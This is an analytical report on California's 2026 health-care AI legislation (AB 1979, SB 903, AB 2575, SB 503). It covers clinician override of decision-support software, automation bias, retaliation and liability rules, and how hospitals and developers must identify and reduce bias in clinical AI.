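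Padilla's office acknowledged that almost a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and that more people were turning to chatbots. This helps explain the concern about unsafe bots, but it also means some people who lost access to a bot might have had trouble finding a therapist.

SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Newsom vetoed it as too broad. That objection is a poor guide to AB 1979, which he signed the same day and which also stops AI from taking over licensed work.

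The two bills would probably have had similar effects on treatment plans. A therapist could use an AI-drafted plan if she reviewed it, but a clinic could not give patients plans that no professional had seen. The phrase "without professional review" states this more clearly, but it does not specify how careful the review must be.

The bills differ more over chatbots' conversations with patients. SB 903 would have barred a clinic's chatbot from interacting with clients independently, without anyone having to prove that a given exchange was therapy. Under AB 1979, someone has to show that the chatbot performed a licensed function. A chatbot that talks to depressed patients between appointments may well be lawful if it only reminds them to do their breathing exercises. If it asks a patient about her suicidal thoughts and decides whether she needs help that night, it is making the kind of assessment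 that a clinician should make.

SB 903 also covered any individual or company offering therapy to the public in California, whereas AB 1979's clinical rules bind only the four kinds of provider it lists. A company that sells a therapy chatbot directly to the public is outside those rules. A solo therapist whose practice doesn't count as a clinic is probably outside them too, because the office definitions refer to physicians. The general licensing laws still apply to both.

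In Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah, a practitioner still authorizes every renewal. A California clinic that set up the same system could argue that the software only recommends and the practitioner decides, but it would also have to preserve the practitioner's ability to refuse. If the clinic later removed the practitioner, the software would be renewing prescriptions independently, and AB 1979 has no exception for pilots.

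Utah's Medical Licensing Board has objected that each renewal requires a new clinical assessment, which makes even the current arrangement harder to defend. On that view, a practitioner who clicks "approve" has not necessarily done the licensed work. If the software screened the patient for side effects and determined that the drug was still suitable, it made the assessment and the practitioner only authorized the result.

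The answer therefore depends on what the licensed function of renewing a prescription involves. If it only means authorizing more of the same drug, the practitioner performs it by approving the request. If it means deciding again whether the drug and dose are right, she has to review enough of the patient's information to decide. California's existing rule on examining patients before prescribing favors the second interpretation, though an earlier examination may sometimes be enough for a routine renewal.

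This suggests a practical test for "independently". A hospital should be able to identify a licensed person who had the relevant information, considered it before the patient was affected, and could have decided otherwise. The statute does not state this test, and hospitals could argue for a looser one because legislators deleted the requirement that a professional actually exercise judgment during drafting. But if approval without any information were enough, a hospital could avoid the ban by paying one doctor to approve everything.

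A state could instead decide to license AI agents themselves. California's current laws don't allow this, because the Medical Practice Act requires a natural person and AB 1979 protects functions that the law reserves for "a person with a professional license". The state would also have to address the nurses' point about accountability. Suspending an AI agent could stop the same service in hundreds of clinics at once, whereas suspending a doctor's license stops only that doctor. A fine or a retraining order would have to be imposed on the company that built the agent or the clinic that used it.

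## Whether clinicians can overrule the software

AB 1979 requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's ability to exercise judgment. That protects patients only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong and feels free to act. An experiment that Assembly staff described to legislators suggests that clinicians often fail to notice. Supporters of AB 2575, one of the two health care bills Newsom vetoed, said that employers make it risky to act. Early versions of AB 2575 were meant to address both problems. The version that reached Newsom mostly covered how employers treat clinicians who disagree with the software and who is liable when no clinician objects.

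### An experiment with a biased model

In a 2023 experiment described in the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), a staff analysis of AB 2575, clinicians used X-rays to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting condition that narrows the airways. The cases were vignettes (descriptions of patients), so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The researchers compared clinicians' accuracy without AI, with a carefully designed AI model, and with a systematically biased model, one that errs in a consistent direction.

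Clinicians diagnosed 73 percent of cases correctly without AI, 76 to 78 percent with the carefully designed model, and 62 percent with the biased model. The biased model therefore added 11 wrong diagnoses per 100 cases, more than twice as many as the carefully designed model prevented.

On these figures, a hospital that couldn't tell its good models from its bad ones would still benefit overall from using them if less than about a fifth of the advice came from models as bad as the biased one. The experiment is therefore a strong reason for hospitals to test their models, but not much of a reason to stop using them.

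Some clinicians also received an explanation of how the AI had reached its answer, but this did not solve the problem. That is discouraging, because explanations are a common remedy for opaque software. One possible reason they failed is that an explanation of a wrong answer can sound plausible, and a clinician who could spot the flaw might not have needed the explanation.

The participants were free to reject the advice, so in the terms of AB 1979 they all retained the ability to exercise independent professional judgment. Their accuracy still fell by 11 points. Accuracy could fall by the same amount on a hospital's wards without the hospital necessarily breaking that law.

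A commentary on the experiment blamed automation bias, but some participants may have trusted the software for sensible reasons. A good doctor gives some weight to an X-ray reading from a colleague who is usually right, and she might treat software the same way if nobody has told her it is unreliable. More time per patient may help a doctor who is not paying attention, but a doctor who has reasonably trusted a bad tool needs to know how often it fails and for which patients.

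Vignettes also differ from hospital work. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test or see whether the antibiotics are working, which gives her more chances to catch a mistake, but she also has other patients waiting. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters more. It also tested diagnosis from X-rays, so it is weaker evidence about a nurse answering alerts or a doctor questioning a chatbot.

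Clinical AI has improved since 2023 and makes fewer errors, but each one may be harder to catch. Suppose an older tool misreads 100 of 1,000 scans and doctors catch 60 of the errors, so 40 reach patients. A newer tool misreads 10, but because doctors rarely see it fail, they catch only two, so eight reach patients. A hospital could reasonably prefer the newer tool, but it should not then present the doctors' review as its main safeguard.

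Both sides of the AB 2575 debate overstated what clinicians catch. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, said in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients. That is very likely true, but nurses cannot count the errors they miss. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter on behalf of a coalition of opponents, assured senators that clinicians "retain full oversight and responsibility". The experiment shows that a clinician with full oversight can still follow a bad model.

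### Alerts, time and employers

Although automation bias leads people to trust software too much, frequent false alarms can make them trust it too little. In the earlier sepsis alert example, the software flagged 116 patients, 16 of whom had sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 86 percent of the time but miss all 16 patients with sepsis.

Checking the 116 alerts at five minutes each would also take a nurse almost ten hours. A hospital that simply tells its staff to be more skeptical of software may reduce automation bias but make this problem worse, because they already have good reason to doubt most of the alerts.

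How easily clinicians can check software depends on what they know independently of it. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, an emergency physician at Kaiser Permanente said that the notes drafted by the AI listening tool typically needed a few corrections. The physician often wanted to delete much of what the tool suggested about diagnosis and treatment, because it sometimes gave minor symptoms almost as much weight as major ones. This physician plainly has no trouble overruling the software, but had just seen the patient and could compare the draft with the visit.

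Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association said that nurses often don't know what information went into a tool and so can't double-check it. A nurse can still notice that a patient looks much sicker than a risk score indicates, but she will find it harder to dispute a score based on laboratory trends she has never seen.

Software can also give clinicians time to think. Sarah Rahman, a physician and the chief medical information officer at Highland Hospital in Oakland, said an AI scribe reduced her mental load enough that she could ask patients questions she might otherwise have skipped. She also warned that the tool may produce a slightly different note from the same visit each time, which she thinks makes it riskier.

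Assembly member Liz Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, said that nurses and other health care workers had told her their bosses expected them to follow the software's output. She called their position a "double bind", because they get the blame if they follow bad advice and risk retaliation if they override it. This is secondhand testimony from the bill's own author, and it doesn't establish how often hospitals punish workers for overrides. But even a few cases of discipline can make nurses cautious about overriding the software.

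Software already evaluates some health care workers. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had made it hard for her to work with technology that scores her empathy. That technology is not clinical AI, but a hospital could use its clinical software to count how often each nurse overrides a recommendation, and a nurse who expected this would have a reason to click "accept".

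Staffing may add to the pressure. The California Nurses Association told legislators that AI tools produce nurse workload assignments and patient acuity scores, which rate how much care a patient needs. If a hospital uses the scores to decide how many nurses a ward gets, a nurse who says a score is too low is also asking her employer to pay for more staff.

### How AB 2575 lost its rules on information

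Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026 with the California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions as sponsors. The 23 April version, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences reproduced in its analysis, required hospitals to give staff information about the software, protected workers from retaliation, and limited the defenses available when a patient was harmed.

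Hospitals would have had to give written notice to everyone who used a clinical decision support system or saw its output. The notice had to cover, among other things:

- who developed the system, what it was for and which patients it was meant for
- its inputs, its known risks and how it produced its outputs
- the data behind it, including known biases and how relevant the data were to the hospital's own setting
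- how the developer had validated it
- a worker's authority to override it when the standard of care or another law made this necessary

New staff would have received the notice when they were hired, and existing staff at least 90 days before the hospital introduced or materially changed a system. Hospitals would also have had to provide an annual inventory of all such systems.

This might have helped with the failure in the 2023 experiment. The explanations there described how the AI reached an answer, whereas the notice would have described the system's general weaknesses. A doctor who knows that a model does badly with older patients can take extra care with an 85-year-old. But a nurse who starts a new job and receives long notices about 30 systems will probably not remember them during a night shift.

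Opponents focused on the cost. The University of California estimated that compliance would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly because it would have to audit every system and extract detailed proprietary information from vendors. Other hospitals would also need vendors to supply much of that information. The California Assembly analysis cites 2023 survey data showing that 79 percent of the hospitals that used predictive models had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. The hospital association also complained that the required fields were designed for modern AI models and made little sense for older software.

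Legislators narrowed the duty in June. The 18 June text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) required hospitals to provide an inventory and summaries of each system only if a user asked for them, and it dropped the statement about the worker's authority to override the software. This version would have cost hospitals less, but a nurse who doubts an alert during a night shift is unlikely to file a request.

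Legislators removed all the disclosure rules in late August, according to successive bill digests collected by CalMatters. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), does not require anyone to give staff information about the software, although the summary at the top of the same page still lists that duty. Without the disclosure rules, the bill no longer did much to help clinicians notice wrong outputs.

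The final text also defined a clinical decision support system as AB 1979 does. Early drafts covered systems that did not use AI, so opponents warned that the bill would burden basic medication alerts and long-established scoring methods. That objection became much weaker once the definition required AI.

### The dispute over discipline

The final bill would have made it state policy that workers providing direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgment, but it would not have created a separate right to override software. It would have barred employers from retaliating against these workers "based solely on" their overriding the software's output or relying on it. The same protection would therefore have covered a nurse who mistakenly followed or rejected a recommendation.

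The words "based solely on" were a response to criticism. An April version of the bill protected any worker who complied with technology that the employer had provided or approved, according to a California legislative committee analysis. Staff of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences recommended supporting the bill, but the board's policy committee decided on 17 April not to recommend a position. Members heard a concern during the discussion that the bill might shield employees from all professional accountability and place it entirely on the employer.

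Under the early wording, a therapist whose software rated a suicidal client as low risk could have relied on the rating, ignored what the client told her, and argued that her clinic could not discipline her. Six days after the meeting, legislators added "solely" and stated that workers still had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and exercise independent judgment.

Hospitals were not satisfied, and in August their coalition told senators that workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override software without review. It also said a hospital could face liability if it responded to a clinician's error with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians assess a colleague's work. After the veto, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* described the bill as prohibiting adverse action "even when a patient is harmed".

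That description leaves out the word "solely" and the list of duties the bill preserved. Under the final text, workers also had to follow their employer's written procedures, unless a procedure required them to accept the software's output or barred them from overriding it. A hospital could have required a nurse to examine every patient with a sepsis alert and record her reasons if she decided against treatment, and could have disciplined her for skipping either step.

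The California Hospital Association's objection was also hard to reconcile with its claim, in *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), that clinicians already hold full authority over care decisions. If they do, a rule against punishing them for using that authority should not have changed much. The association may have been thinking of doctors when it made the claim and of nurses and other workers when it objected, since a nurse cannot replace a doctor's treatment plan with her own. But AB 2575 protected judgments only within a worker's scope of practice.

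The California Medical Association opposed the bill too, so this was not simply a dispute between clinicians and their employers.

Cases are harder when the override is itself the alleged mistake. Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert because she thinks the patient is only dehydrated, the patient dies, and the hospital suspends her. The hospital says it suspended her for poor care, while she says it was for overriding the software. Both are describing the same act, so it is hard to decide whether the override was the only reason for the suspension without judging whether the override was reasonable.

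The bill gave this task to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces many of California's employment laws. The commissioner could consider evidence that the worker had failed in a professional duty but did not have to rule on whether she had. The decision also would not have settled any malpractice case or disciplinary action against her license.

An investigator could often avoid the clinical question by comparing how the hospital treated similar cases. If the hospital suspended this nurse but gave extra training to others who missed sepsis with no software involved, her override is a likely reason for the difference. If it suspended all of them, her case is weak. This method wouldn't work in a hospital with few comparable cases, where the commissioner might have needed expert advice.

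### Blaming the clinician who did not override

The liability clause dealt with lawsuits over harm to patients. In such a lawsuit, a superseding cause is a later event that relieves a defendant of liability for an injury their mistake helped cause. If software wrongly rates a patient as low risk and a nurse sends the patient home, the developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override the rating was a superseding cause and that the developer owes nothing.

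AB 2575 would have barred that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, including a hospital. National Nurses United said this would stop companies from using health care workers as scapegoats.

Under AB 316, an earlier California law described in a California Legislature analysis, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not stop a developer from arguing that the clinician who was supposed to check the AI is entirely to blame.

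Under the clause, defendants could still have disputed whether the software caused the injury, and could have presented evidence of comparative fault, which lets a court divide responsibility among several parties. In the example, a jury could have assigned 70 percent of the fault to the nurse and 30 percent to the developer, but the developer could not have argued that her failure to override the software reduced its own share to zero.

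A late amendment that developers had requested also allowed a defendant to show that it took reasonable precautions, such as clearly warning the hospital about the system's limits. A developer could have cited a warning that clinicians must verify every output and asked the jury to assign most of the fault to the nurse. The clause also did not apply to malpractice actions against licensed people who provide direct care.

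It is uncertain how much the clause would have changed case outcomes. Courts generally ask whether a later event was foreseeable, and a foreseeable mistake by someone else usually doesn't relieve the earlier party of responsibility. A patient's lawyer could use the 2023 experiment to argue that developers and hospitals should expect clinicians to follow bad advice some of the time. If courts accept this, the superseding cause defense will often fail even without AB 2575. The clause would have settled the point for patients and spared them the expense of arguing it in each case.

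### The veto and the protections that remain

AB 2575 had more trouble getting through the legislature than the two bills Newsom signed. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that the Senate agreed on 28 August to reconsider its vote. The Senate passed the bill on 31 August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the same day by 51 votes to 16.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected in his veto message that the retaliation rules would have the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. He did not discuss the liability clause in the message, so his view of it is unknown.

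His objection had some basis, because cases like the nurse's suspension would have been hard to decide without any clinical judgment. But he gave little weight to the final text, which expressly relieved the commissioner of ruling on the standard of care. Legislators could have met the objection by having a licensing board advise on clinical questions. They could also pass the liability clause separately, since it doesn't involve the commissioner.

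Cost may also have counted against the bill, although the reported objection was about expertise. In July the Labor Commissioner's office expected to spend $3 million to $7 million a year on enforcement, according to Capitol Weekly. The earlier Assembly analysis gave only a lower bound of $300,000 a year.

Clinicians still have some protection. A hospital that punished every override would risk breaching AB 1979, although that law has no retaliation rule like the one in AB 2575. The ordinary standard of care also helps a clinician who had good reason to reject the software, but only in a malpractice case or before a licensing board. It does not stop an employer from giving that clinician worse shifts in retaliation.

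General laws against retaliation may fill part of the gap. Section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code protects health facility staff who complain to the facility or to a government agency about the quality of care. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law or who refuse to take part in one. Neither was written for disputes with software. A nurse who reports that a sepsis alert keeps missing patients has probably complained about the quality of care, but only clicking "decline" may not count as a complaint.

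Unions could also negotiate the missing protection without a new law, through employment contracts that bar discipline based solely on an override. The California Nurses Association and its national affiliate have more than 100,000 members at over 200 facilities in the state. Nurses outside a union and most doctors in private practice would not benefit. Their safest course after overruling the software is probably to record the clinical reasons in the patient's chart and report any recurring fault to the hospital in writing.

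## Finding and reducing bias in clinical software

In the 2023 experiment, a biased model misled clinicians who were free to reject its advice, so hospitals can't rely on clinicians alone to catch bias. SB 503 requires developers and deployers to look for bias in the software. Earlier versions of the bill included regular testing, independent audits, and reports to the state, but legislators dropped all three.

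### How bias gets into clinical software

Health care providers across the country used software from Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, to choose patients for care management, which gives extra support to people with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that the software gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its designers used cost as a proxy for need. Assembly Health Committee staff explain that the health care system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions.

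Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One patient's care costs $12,000 a year, and the other's costs $8,000 because she has trouble getting appointments. A model that predicted both costs to the dollar would still rank her lower. More accurate predictions would not solve this problem, because the mistake was choosing to predict cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, who wrote SB 503, says in her fact sheet on the bill that changing one variable reduced the bias by more than 80 percent. The fact sheet wrongly describes the software's maker as a large language model company.

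Unlike Optum's software, a 2007 calculator used race as an input when estimating whether a woman who had previously had a cesarean section could safely give birth vaginally. A 2017 study found that it gave Black and Latino patients lower chances of success than similar white patients. As a result, doctors performed more cesareans on Black and Latino patients. Removing race from the inputs would have helped with this calculator but not with Optum's software.

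In a study published in March 2025, researchers at the University of California, Davis tested a model that predicts which patients will need emergency or hospital care. They compared its predictions with 12 months of results and found that it underestimated the risk for African American and Hispanic patients. They then looked for a better score threshold for offering these patients help.

The Davis method compares predictions with actual hospital visits, so it can miss the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found. If some sick patients avoid hospitals because they fear deportation or cannot pay, a model can predict their visits correctly and still underestimate their need for care. A hospital should therefore ask what a model predicts before checking its accuracy.

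Large language models can pick up bias from medical writing. Weber Pierson's fact sheet cites a 2023 study in which four commercial models all repeated outdated race-based medicine in some form, including made-up equations. Those models are now obsolete, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

### What developers and hospitals must do

Developers and deployers must both make reasonable efforts to identify clinical decision support systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased impact. The test is the system's effect on patients, so a developer cannot avoid it by leaving race out of the inputs.

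Legislators removed resource allocation from SB 503's scope, so the law might not cover Optum's software today, even though that software is the best-known example of the problem the law addresses. A patient's lawyer could argue that care management is treatment, but a hospital could answer that it was only allocating places in a program.

The protected characteristics come from the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by California businesses. They include race, sex, disability, religion, primary language, sexual orientation and immigration status. Legislative staff described this list as broader than the federal one. It is longer, but it omits age, which a federal rule covers. A model that misses heart attacks in patients over 80 might therefore raise no issue under SB 503.

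Hospitals will find some of these characteristics hard to study. They usually record a patient's primary language so they know when to call an interpreter, but few would want to ask about immigration status just to test an alert, and the question might frighten patients away.

Developers must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of biased impact in the systems identified. They must also give hospitals a statement of each system's intended uses and its known or foreseeable risks. GovBuddy's copy of the final text lists seven kinds of documentation that go with the statement:

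- a summary of the types of training data, including how well they represent different groups if demographic data are available
- how the developer evaluated the system's performance, its limitations and the reduction of biased impacts
- a summary of how the developer checked the training data for suitability and possible bias
- the intended benefits and expected outputs
- any known or foreseeable risk of biased impacts and the developer's efforts to reduce it
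- recommendations for using and monitoring the system and for reducing risks
- any other documentation that hospitals reasonably need to understand the outputs and monitor for bias

The list requires developers to explain how they evaluated a system, but it does not expressly require results for each group. If a developer's tests showed that an alert missed more women than men, the developer would have to disclose this as a known risk. If the developer never compared the alert's performance for women and men, it would have no such result to disclose. A hospital could use the last item on the list to request the comparison.

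ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, asked Newsom to veto the bill partly because it does not protect trade secrets in these documents. The law has no trade-secret clause, but most of the items about data are "high-level summaries" that the developer must give to its hospital customers, not to the public. SB 503 also does not forbid the developer from asking those customers to sign a confidentiality agreement.

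Developers must provide the documents when a hospital requests them or at the initial sale, whichever comes first, and again when they release a material update. This wording fits new purchases better than software bought before 2027, because a developer might argue that the initial sale came first and that the law did not yet apply. The better reading is probably that a hospital can still request the documents, since hospitals will already own most of the software in use in January 2027. Under either reading, the developer would have to provide the documents when it releases a material update.

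Developers may meet the documentation duty by following recognized industry standards for bias testing that a range of interested parties agreed on. They may also supply the results of regular impact assessments that use industry-accepted methods. One candidate is the "applied model card" from the Coalition for Health AI, which Assembly floor staff compared to a nutrition label. The coalition includes health systems, academics and patient advocates, and had published a draft template by July 2025. This option covers only the documentation, so a developer that completes a model card must still make reasonable efforts to reduce bias.

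The exception for systems that a hospital builds for its own use applies only if equivalent information is "readily available" to the hospital. If the only person who knew which patients were in the training data has left, that information is not readily available. Even when the exception applies, the hospital must still identify, reduce and monitor the risk of bias.

Hospitals must regularly monitor the identified systems, whether they built or bought them, and take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to reduce the risk. SB 503 does not define "regularly" or set a maximum acceptable gap between groups. It also sets no penalties of its own.

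### Systems that nobody has identified

Paragraph (1) requires developers and hospitals to look for risky systems. All the later duties apply only to systems "identified pursuant to paragraph (1)", so if neither the developer nor the hospital identifies a system, the developer does not have to provide documents about it and the hospital does not have to monitor it.

This is partly circular, because a hospital needs to know about a model's training data to judge whether it might be biased, but the developer must provide that information only once the system has been identified as possibly biased. Monitoring has the same problem. The Davis researchers found their model's errors by checking a year of results, but SB 503 would not clearly require a hospital to check a model that nobody suspected of bias.

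A developer that identifies its product as potentially biased also takes a legal risk, because it creates a record that a patient's lawyer could use. Compliance with SB 503 is not a defense to a discrimination claim, so some developers will be tempted to identify as few systems as they can.

Still, the gap may be smaller than it looks, because "reasonably foreseeable" is a broad phrase and researchers have documented bias in clinical models for years. A developer that sells 20 models trained on past patient records would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a risk in any of them. If it never checked them for bias, it has probably failed to make reasonable efforts.

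The text also doesn't specify who must identify the systems. Since the paragraph applies to both hospitals and developers, a hospital can argue that its own identification obliges the developer to provide the documents. A developer would answer that it must provide them only for systems it has identified itself. The hospital's reading fits the wording better, because the law refers to systems identified under the paragraph rather than by the developer.

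Several summaries omit this limit. The official digest, which CalMatters reproduces, describes a duty to monitor clinical decision support systems without restricting it to identified systems. Reed Smith describes the developer's documentation duty without that restriction too. Nonalgorithmic says both developers and deployers must document the risks, but the final text requires this only of developers, so a hospital has the duty only if it is also a developer.

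A hospital that relied on these summaries would do more than the law requires. That mistake is fairly harmless and might even be sensible policy, since deciding that a system carries no foreseeable risk takes some investigation, and a basic comparison of results between groups may not take much more. But the summaries may not help a hospital in a dispute with a vendor, because the vendor would point to the limit in the law's text.

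### A hypothetical sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 inpatients a year whose primary language is English and 2,500 whose primary language is Spanish. Two percent of each group develop sepsis. The hospital's alert catches 160 of the 200 English speakers with sepsis (80 percent) and 30 of the 50 Spanish speakers with sepsis (60 percent).

Overall, the alert catches 76 percent of cases, which may look acceptable on a monthly report. The hospital sees the problem only if it calculates the rate for each group separately. If the alert had worked equally well for both groups, it would have caught ten more cases among Spanish speakers.

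To count sepsis cases properly, the hospital first has to review final diagnoses, including those of patients who never triggered an alert. If it counts only patients whose alerts led to a sepsis test, it will leave out many of those the alert missed. Final diagnoses may still be a poor measure if doctors miss sepsis more often in Spanish speakers, just as cost was a poor measure of need.

The hospital then has to consider whether the gap could be due to chance. The usual 95 percent margin of error puts the true gap between about 5 and 35 points, so it is probably real but could be small. A hospital with a fifth as many patients would have only ten Spanish speakers with sepsis. If its alert caught six of them, the same 20-point gap could easily be due to chance. Small hospitals may need to combine several years of data or ask the developer for results from other customers.

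ATA Action also objected to SB 503's definition of biased impact as harm to "an individual", because discrimination law often compares groups and one patient's bad outcome can have many causes. This would be a real problem in a lawsuit about one missed case. It is less of a problem for monitoring, because a hospital can only estimate the risk to a Spanish-speaking patient from outcomes among Spanish speakers as a group.

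Next, the hospital should find out why the alert misses these patients. Suppose it relies partly on symptoms that nurses enter at admission, and that nurses often leave those fields blank while they wait for an interpreter. The hospital now has several options, with these invented results:

| Option | English speakers caught (of 200) | Spanish speakers caught (of 50) | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
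| Change nothing | 160 (80%) | 30 (60%) | 1,225 |
| Lower the threshold for everyone | 180 (90%) | 38 (76%) | 2,205 |
| Lower it for Spanish speakers only | 160 (80%) | 40 (80%) | 1,470 |
| Get interpreters to admissions sooner | 160 (80%) | 38 (76%) | 1,225 |

Lowering the threshold for everyone catches the most patients, but it leaves a 14-point gap and adds 980 false alarms. The share of alerts that are correct falls from 13 to 9 percent, so nurses have more reason to ignore them.

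Lowering the threshold only for Spanish speakers closes the gap with far fewer false alarms than lowering it for everyone. But the hospital would be treating patients differently because of a protected characteristic, as happened with the cesarean calculator, and should get legal advice first. The purpose here is different because the change gives the disadvantaged group more attention, but SB 503 does not specify whether that makes it lawful.

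Providing interpreters sooner deals with the cause. The alert then catches as many Spanish speakers as it would with a lower threshold for everyone, with no extra false alarms. Earlier interpreting would also improve their care in other ways, but it costs money every year. The hospital could also ask the developer to make the alert less dependent on those fields, which might help every customer with the same problem.

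"Proportionate" presumably means the response should match the harm. Sepsis can kill within days, so a hospital that found this gap would struggle to justify waiting a year for the next software update. It could probably wait to fix a similar gap in a tool that suggests skin creams.

Finally, the hospital should check what happens after the alert. If the alert catches 80 percent of cases in both groups but Spanish speakers wait an hour longer for antibiotics, the alert's own statistics will not show that unfair delay. SB 503 covers worse "outcomes" as well as worse access, so a hospital should measure the time to treatment in each group, and deaths if it has enough cases.

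### How many hospitals check

In 2023, 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models, according to survey data cited in a California Legislature analysis. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025), which draws on the same survey, found that 61 percent of these hospitals had used their own data to evaluate the models for accuracy, but only 44 percent had done so for bias.

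According to federal figures for 2024, 71 percent of hospitals reported using predictive AI, and about three-quarters of those reported evaluating it for bias. That may reflect real progress, but the hospitals were describing their own work, and a yes is little evidence of how thorough the checks were. A hospital that glanced at one model's results by sex could give the same answer as one that ran the full comparison above.

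An August 2022 survey by California's attorney general found that the state's hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that decision-making tools were ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into how vendors modeled the data. The documentation rules in SB 503 address this.

The Davis researchers consider these checks feasible with a part-time statistical analyst, even for a vendor's model. But their nine-step method came from a university health system, and Assembly Health Committee staff warned that some providers would find this level of analysis difficult.

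Clinics for low-income patients have the least money to spare. In 2024 the California Health Care Foundation held focus groups with 45 leaders of such organizations, and many said they could not afford to add new digital tools to their work. The patients SB 503 is meant to protect often use these clinics. If a clinic has no analyst, the developer's documents and recommendations may be its only real source of information about bias.

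### Testing, audits and reports

SB 503 began as a state version of a federal rule. According to Senate Judiciary Committee staff, the April 2025 text covered any tool that supports clinical decisions, even one without software. It required hospitals and developers to identify tools with inputs that measured a protected characteristic. It also required developers to have every tool tested for biased impacts at least every three years.

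That testing rule would have avoided the circularity in the final law, because it applied whether or not anyone had identified a tool as risky. Legislators had removed it by 30 June 2025. The bill now covered only AI, used the broader test of foreseeable effects, and required hospitals to monitor the systems identified. In effect, this replaced a regular task for developers with one for hospitals. The California Hospital Association nevertheless moved to support the bill, noting that federal law already required identifying tools and reducing the risk.

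In July, the Assembly privacy committee added a requirement for independent audits. From 1 January 2030, each developer would have had to submit its AI systems to an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. Committee staff argued that without audits it would be hard to tell whether developers were complying, since many users of these systems know little about the relevant standards. The 2030 start date was meant to give a market for auditors time to develop. Hospitals that only used the software would not have needed an audit.

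Technology and medical device companies objected. ATA Action (2025) could not tell whether the auditor should examine the developer's procedures or the AI system itself, and pointed out that the bill set no qualifications for auditors. It also worried about giving unreleased products to outsiders. TechNet, an association of technology executives, argued that AI auditing was still immature and that the cost could delay life-saving tools.

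The bill was confusing because it required developers to submit their systems, but asked the auditor to assess whether the developers had met their duties. Legislators could have fixed this by rewriting a sentence or two. The shortage of qualified auditors was a weaker objection, because the requirement was more than four years away.

The University of California expected vendors to pass the cost of audits on to its hospitals, and said audits would discourage its medical centers from building their own AI. The committee had meant to cover only the largest and best-resourced organizations, but ran out of time to write that limit into the text.

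On 4 September 2025 legislators replaced the audits with reports. From 2027, developers and deployers would have had to report their compliance efforts to the State Department of Public Health and keep records of them. According to the floor analysis of that version, the department would not have had to inspect or test any AI system itself. The public could therefore have read hospitals' claims about their compliance without anyone having checked them.

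Even so, the department expected to spend about $9.3 million a year at first and to need about 47 full-time staff, partly to write regulations defining "reasonable efforts" and partly to survey health facilities. That estimate was made for the version of the bill that required audits, and staff repeated it unchanged in September.

LegiScan's *CA SB503* shows that the bill stalled six days later, when an Assembly member had it moved to the inactive file. By then the California Hospital Association had gone from support to ["support if amended"]. It may have changed its position because the reports would have been a new burden on its members.

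SB 503 came back on 12 August 2026, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026), and passed both houses within two weeks. The final text replaces the reports with the developer's documentation. Legislators may have dropped the reports to save the state money, since collecting them would take more staff.

The result is close to what TechNet proposed in 2025, which was that developers publish documentation of how they evaluate and reduce bias, in place of audits. The main difference is that SB 503 sends the documents to hospitals and gives researchers and patient groups no right to see them, while TechNet's proposal would have made them public so that regulators and others could assess compliance.

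### The federal rules

SB 503 started from a federal rule that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024. The rule carries out Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A second set of federal rules, HTI-1, requires companies that sell certified electronic health record software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supply with it.

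| | SB 503 | Section 1557 rule | HTI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers, hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices | Providers and insurers that receive federal health funds | Developers of certified health record software |
| Tools | AI that aids clinical decisions | Any tool that supports clinical decisions, including flowcharts | Predictive tools supplied with the software |
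| Main duty | Identify, reduce and monitor risks; developers supply documents | Do not discriminate; identify certain tools and reduce their risk | Show users how the tool works and how its developer tested it |

The Section 1557 rule is stronger than SB 503 in one respect. It forbids hospitals from discriminating through their decision tools, while SB 503 requires only reasonable efforts and steps to find and reduce bias. A hospital could therefore comply with SB 503 and still have a biased alert.

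The federal rule's duty to search for risky tools is narrower, however, and covers only those that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. That includes the cesarean calculator but not Optum's software, whose bias came from using cost. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to Optum's software, but the rule would not specifically require a hospital to look for it. The rule also does not expressly require monitoring, though it describes the duty to identify tools as ongoing.

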